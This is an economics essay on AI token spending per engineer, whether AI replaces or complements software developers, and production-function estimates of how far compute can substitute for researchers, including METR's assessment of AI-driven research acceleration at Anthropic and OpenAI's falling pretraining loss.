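A budget can also pass the test and still be too large. Suppose $1,500 of tokens raises an engineer's output by 25 percent, worth about $4,700, and $5,000 raises it by 35 percent, worth about $6,500. Both budgets return more than they cost, but the extra $3,500 of tokens adds only about $1,900 of work, so the firm should choose the smaller budget. Limits like Uber's make sense even for a firm that gains a lot from AI.

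At He and colleagues' company, the bill for one coding tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Part of the increase came from developers switching from another tool, Cursor, whose cost the figures leave out, and from AI spreading to more of the company's work. The figures don't show how much the last few hundred dollars per developer added to output.

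### Replacing engineers or making them more valuable

AI tokens could replace engineers or make each engineer worth more to employ. The same increase in output can lead to either result, depending on how much more software a firm wants.

A hypothetical firm has ten engineers who each cost $18,700 a month. It gives each of them $3,000 of tokens a month, and each then does 46 percent more work. If the firm wants no more software than before, seven engineers can produce it, and the monthly bill for engineers and tokens falls from $187,000 to about $152,000. If it wants twice as much software, it needs 14 engineers, so it hires four. It hires only if it wants over 46 percent more software. The payroll and weather companies in the earlier example likewise used different amounts of extra computing when its price fell.

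Hiring data so far give some support to the idea that tokens make engineers more valuable. In *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, Kharazian (2026) linked Ramp's spending records to workforce data for more than 21,000 American firms and found that those adopting AI increased employment by 10 percent, including entry-level jobs. The figure covers all staff, so a firm could have cut programmers while hiring salespeople. A start-up that has just raised money may also hire people and buy tokens without either causing the other.

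The timing of token use also suggests that people are still closely involved. If AI agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14 percent of weekly use. Stevens (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which is about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Stevens concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use.

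That conclusion is a little too strong, because the activity of automated agents can also follow the working week. Uber reports that a growing share of its AI sessions start without a person, including sessions in which agents review code. An agent that reviews engineers' pull requests has few to review on a Sunday, even if nobody supervises it. Stevens's figures support the claim that AI use depends on employees' work better than the claim that employees direct each step.

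Layoffs at technology companies are the main evidence on the other side. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to cut about 8,000 jobs and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. Meta's memo said this was partly to "offset the other investments we're making". Meta builds AI models and data centres, so it could cut staff to pay for machines even if AI did none of the staff's work. The payroll savings would also be small compared with such investments. At Tunguz's figure of $224,000 each, 8,000 employees cost $1.8 billion a year, about 0.25% of the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud and internet companies were on course to spend in 2026.

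The two studies of programmers' output also fit the view that tokens and engineers work best together, at least for now, because the extra code created more work for people at later stages. Better automated review and testing could weaken that link. Demirer told Eastwood that firms should use smaller teams but could keep all their developers and have more teams working on more projects.

Salaries would be a useful test of whether engineers have become more valuable, since firms should bid them up if so. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for developers' pay is for May 2025, a month before the company in He and colleagues' study set its target, so it is too early to show any effect of the large token budgets that followed.

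## Economic models of how far compute can replace researchers

AI companies employ people to improve AI as well as to write products, and they already spend most of their research budgets on compute. Nobody knows how much more progress they would make by buying more compute for the same number of researchers. The first statistical estimates, from 2025, supported opposite conclusions depending on how experiments were counted. AI systems have since taken over part of the researchers' work, so spending on compute now buys some research labour too.

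### How money becomes capability

An AI company can get a more capable model by training it with more compute or by finding a better method, such as a model design that gets the same result with less compute. Finding better methods takes people or AI systems to think of ideas, and compute to test them, usually in smaller training runs.

The gains from larger training runs and better methods multiply. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, combines them into a measure called effective compute. If a new model is trained with twice the compute of the last one, using methods that need half as much compute for the same performance, its effective compute is four times as large.

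Economists often describe the search for better methods with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here *Y* is research output, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour and *a* is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*). When *r* is zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^a × L^(1−a).

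Suppose *a* is 0.5 and a company starts with one unit of compute and one of labour, which together produce one unit of research. It then buys more compute and hires nobody.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the compute | With 100 times | With unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). More compute shrinks 0.5/K towards zero but doesn't change 0.5/L, so output never passes 2. The company ends up with machines that could run more experiments than its researchers have time to design. Output has a ceiling like this at every elasticity below 1, though its height also depends on the weights. If *a* were 0.8, the ceiling would be 5.

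When the price of compute halves and pay stays the same, a company that minimises its costs multiplies its compute per researcher by 2 to the power of the elasticity. The weather company in the earlier example quadrupled its use, which implies an elasticity of 2, while the payroll company increased its use by half, which implies about 0.6.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily compute replaces researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, with estimates of each company's pay, headcount, research compute and GPU rental costs. Compute per employee rose steeply as compute became cheaper relative to pay. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that compute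 replaces researchers easily.

In their other estimate, Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of units of compute, because a useful experiment may have to get larger as the leading models do. They divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of full-size experiments it could run. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the margin of error includes zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

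The same history can imply an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of either 2 or zero, depending on whether we measure compute or experiments. Suppose researchers' pay doesn't change, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the leading models come to need 100 times as much compute. A company responds by buying 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in compute, a tenfold fall in price has led to a hundredfold rise in use per researcher, so the elasticity is 2. Measured in experiments, each one now costs ten times as much, but the company still runs the same number per researcher, so the elasticity is zero.

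The choice between the two depends on whether the smallest useful experiment grows along with the leading models. If researchers always need a test at a thousandth of full size, even that small test takes 100 times as much compute when the models do. Compute is a good replacement for researchers only if a test of fixed size stays informative as the models grow.

The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. With a fixed ratio, the number of full-size experiments never changes in their data, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites.

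The 2.58 estimate also depends on the sample and on how compute is priced. It drops to 1.49 in the 16 observations since 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, although a value below 1 implies a ceiling on what more compute can achieve. That ceiling matters little for an ordinary research budget. With equal weights on compute and researchers, an estimate of 0.89 puts it at more than 300 times the original output, and ten times the compute still gives 2.9 times the research.

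A more serious problem is that companies learned over these years that larger models worked better, and would have bought more compute even at a constant price. The method counts such purchases as substitution. Whitfill and Wu tried to isolate changes in price by using local wages for skilled workers, and got estimates of 2.77 and 0.13. But wages and model sizes both rose over the same decade, so this may not solve the problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still cites their study when it lists experiments as a possible bottleneck.

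### Getting the same capability from less compute

Better methods reduce the compute that a given capability needs, so the same budget buys more each year even if chips don't improve. Prices give a rough idea of how fast methods are improving. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper computing on newer chips accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and the remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7 comes from better methods and any cuts in suppliers' profit margins.

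That rate applies to using finished models, and the compute needed to train them may fall at a different rate. For example, a small model is cheap to run, so a company can lower its price per answer by training one for longer than usual, even though that training takes more compute.

It is also unclear how much compute it took to find these methods. Suppose one method halves the compute needed at every model size, while another saves nothing on a small model but 90 percent on a model a thousand times larger. A laboratory with too few chips to train the larger model would find the first method and discard the second. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks much of the progress may come from methods that help only at large scale. If so, a company that stopped enlarging its training runs would eventually run short of improvements, however many researchers it had.

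### When compute can run researchers

The production function treats compute and labour as separate purchases. Whitfill and Wu also consider a future AI that can do everything a human researcher does. Research labour is then

L = H + (A × K_inf) / c

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *K_inf* the compute available for running AI researchers, *A* the efficiency of current methods and *c* the compute that one AI researcher needs when *A* is 1. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough machines for 1,000 AI ones has 2,000 in all. If better methods double *A*, it has 3,000, without hiring anyone or buying a chip.

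This removes the limit on how much output money can buy. A company with ten times the budget can pay for ten times as many experiments and ten times as much research labour, and the formula then gives ten times the output at any elasticity.

The elasticity of substitution still matters if the company can't get more chips, because AI researchers and experiments run on the same chips. Suppose the company moves half its chips from experiments to AI researchers, and this raises its research labour tenfold. Research output rises to 3.7 times its previous level at an elasticity of 2, and to 2.2 times at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, it falls by 5 percent because the added labour can't make up for losing half the experiments.

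With a fixed stock of chips, the elasticity also affects whether progress could feed on itself in what Whitfill and Wu call an intelligence explosion: AI researchers find better methods, better methods allow more AI researchers, and each round is faster than the last. In their model, methods improve at a rate proportional to

A^φ × F^λ

where *F* is the output of the production function. The exponent *φ* measures how past progress affects new discoveries, and *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires *φ* + *λ* to be more than 1. At exactly 1, labour's contribution counts only in proportion to its weight, so the condition is *φ* + (1 − *a*)*λ* > 1. For example, a *φ* of 0.5 and a *λ* of 0.6 would be enough in the first case but not, with equal weights, in the second. Below 1, experiments limit everything,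 and an explosion requires *φ* itself to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a constant team of humans could then set off an explosion without any AI researchers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen staff and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

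METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of it.

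Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even the published trend depends partly on models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The index covers tasks with clear right answers, and METR was unsure how far the result applies to other work.

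If AI did double the pace of capability progress, it must have more than doubled research labour, as Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, and growth in training compute did not speed up, so methods must have been improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function and experiments kept to their old trend, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, which is four- to ninefold. Cotra thinks the current figure may be about ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and a faster pace uses them up sooner.

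Anthropic's code output suggests a smaller number. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. A Cobb-Douglas function of coding and other work then gives the square root of eight, or 2.8 times the research labour. The result hardly changes if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5 or 2, which give 2.75 and 2.91 respectively. Kwa settled on about 2.5, since AI may write longer or less useful code than people.

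Kwa's calculation starts from AI's help with coding and leaves out any help with planning or analysis. Cotra's starts from the acceleration and assumes that AI caused it, so the result would be too high if something else did. Kwa cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, Kwa's figure of 2.5 times the labour would speed up research about 1.7-fold, and doubling the speed would take 3.5 times the labour.

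### Other explanations for the acceleration

Some of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI may have come from more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, so doubling progress doesn't require 3.5 times the labour. Tadepalli concluded that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, gives Tadepalli's split as 44 percent for AI, 36 percent for research compute and 20 percent unexplained.

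This model describes what Anthropic ought to have done, and the company's accounts offer a rough check on what it did. Compute for everything except serving customers cost about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and $6.5 billion a year later, a fivefold rise. The whole compute bill had been growing about fourfold a year. If the difference between fivefold and fourfold was the acceleration in research compute, it would have sped up progress by only about 10 percent. But these spending figures combine experiments with the final training runs, and compute for experiments could have grown much faster than the total.

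The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggested a different cause for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's acceleration came a year later and looks similar, so the same change in training, made later, could explain it. That would fit METR's smaller figure of 1.4 for all developers together.

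Changes in training can also make an index exaggerate general progress. Epoch AI looked for the earlier acceleration in an index built from a coding test called WeirdML and found none. The test allows five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training had not focused on those conditions.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double research output while compute stayed on its old path. Cotra estimates that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before, which would be at or beyond that limit. This acceleration is evidence against a very low elasticity if AI caused most of it, but not if experiments grew along with labour or a new kind of training caused it. Davidson similarly thinks METR's finding weighs against the view that extra labour barely helps, but he leaves open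 the possibility that compute will cap research at several times today's pace.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

METR's other analysis concerns the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hoping that AI developers would use loss as a common measure for safety standards.

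*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, and the recent model gives it 47 percent.

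More training compute, better methods, better data and AI assistance would all lower loss, so a faster fall in loss does not show what caused it. Loss also misses a large part of AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by trying and being scored. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore come from that stage without changing its loss.

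Slow progress before 2026 also makes the change look larger. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, as much as the fitted line falls in more than three and a half years, so there was probably little further progress between GPT-4 and the start of 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. If so, the sharp fall is mostly catch-up, and AI researchers contributed little to it.

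If gw is right, those two years are weak evidence for Davidson's concern about scale. OpenAI's researchers kept working while pretraining runs stayed about the same size, but the improvement came only when the runs grew. Perhaps their methods needed the larger scale, or perhaps the methods worked at any size but OpenAI didn't use them until its next big model.

The measures also give conflicting results. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two indices of capability did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing more tokens before they answer.

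### Whether capital can buy research labour

Investors have always been able to pay researchers, but researchers take years to train and months to recruit. If AI can do research, investors could buy research labour as quickly as they buy machines. The argument is that investors buy chips to run AI researchers, and these find better methods that let the same chips run more and better researchers. Each step already happens at least in part, but each has a limit.

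A single company can buy more chips more reliably than the whole industry can. Anthropic got extra capacity in 2026 by paying a premium for short-term contracts. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and when one company outbids another, research labour mostly moves between them. Falling AI prices, by contrast, help everyone. If prices keep falling at the same rate, AI research work that takes $1 million of compute now will cost $100,000 to $200,000 next year.

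Compute can't yet fully replace researchers. METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in a document quoted by Kwa that AI's help was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". People still have to decide which questions are worth an expensive experiment and what a confusing result means.

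As with software releases, the work left to people limits the gain. If people still have to do a fifth of each project, they can complete at most five times as many projects, however much AI labour they have. If AI could also do half of that fifth, they could complete up to ten times as many.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a model. As technology advances, each unit of compute supplies more AI research labour, and separately, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. More capital immediately buys more copies of an existing AI researcher, but it can widen the range of tasks AI can do only by funding a better model, which is what the research was supposed to produce. The model deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether those needs would stop the process first.

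Adding research labour leads to better methods only if the ideas it produces can be tested. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who described the team as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code. That fits the low-elasticity case, in which extra labour makes experiments scarcer. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Tadepalli takes METR's finding to mean that Anthropic can simply buy more research compute. If so, every step still requires capital for machines, and AI labour increases the demand for them.

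*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* identifies data as another possible bottleneck. Better methods and more chips may not help much if a model lacks examples to learn from. A company can pay experts to write examples, and AI can generate problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and much of programming. Learning is harder to speed up in a field like medicine, where the useful data come from patients whose treatment takes months.

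For progress to keep accelerating, better methods must also strengthen the next round of research by more than ideas get harder to find. Davidson divides this loop into three links: more capable AI supplies research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort improves AI. After METR's assessment, he raised his estimate of the first link a lot, the second only slightly, because research also depends on experiments, and the third a little. He still thinks it "could go either way" whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute.

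In practice, compute grows about threefold a year by Kwa's estimate, which under Greenblatt's formula increases research effort 1.6-fold even if labour doesn't change. If compute grew eightfold in two years while AI raised research labour 3.5-fold, research effort would grow about fivefold. Labour would contribute a factor of 2 and compute a factor of 2.5, so buying more compute would still account for more than half of the gain.
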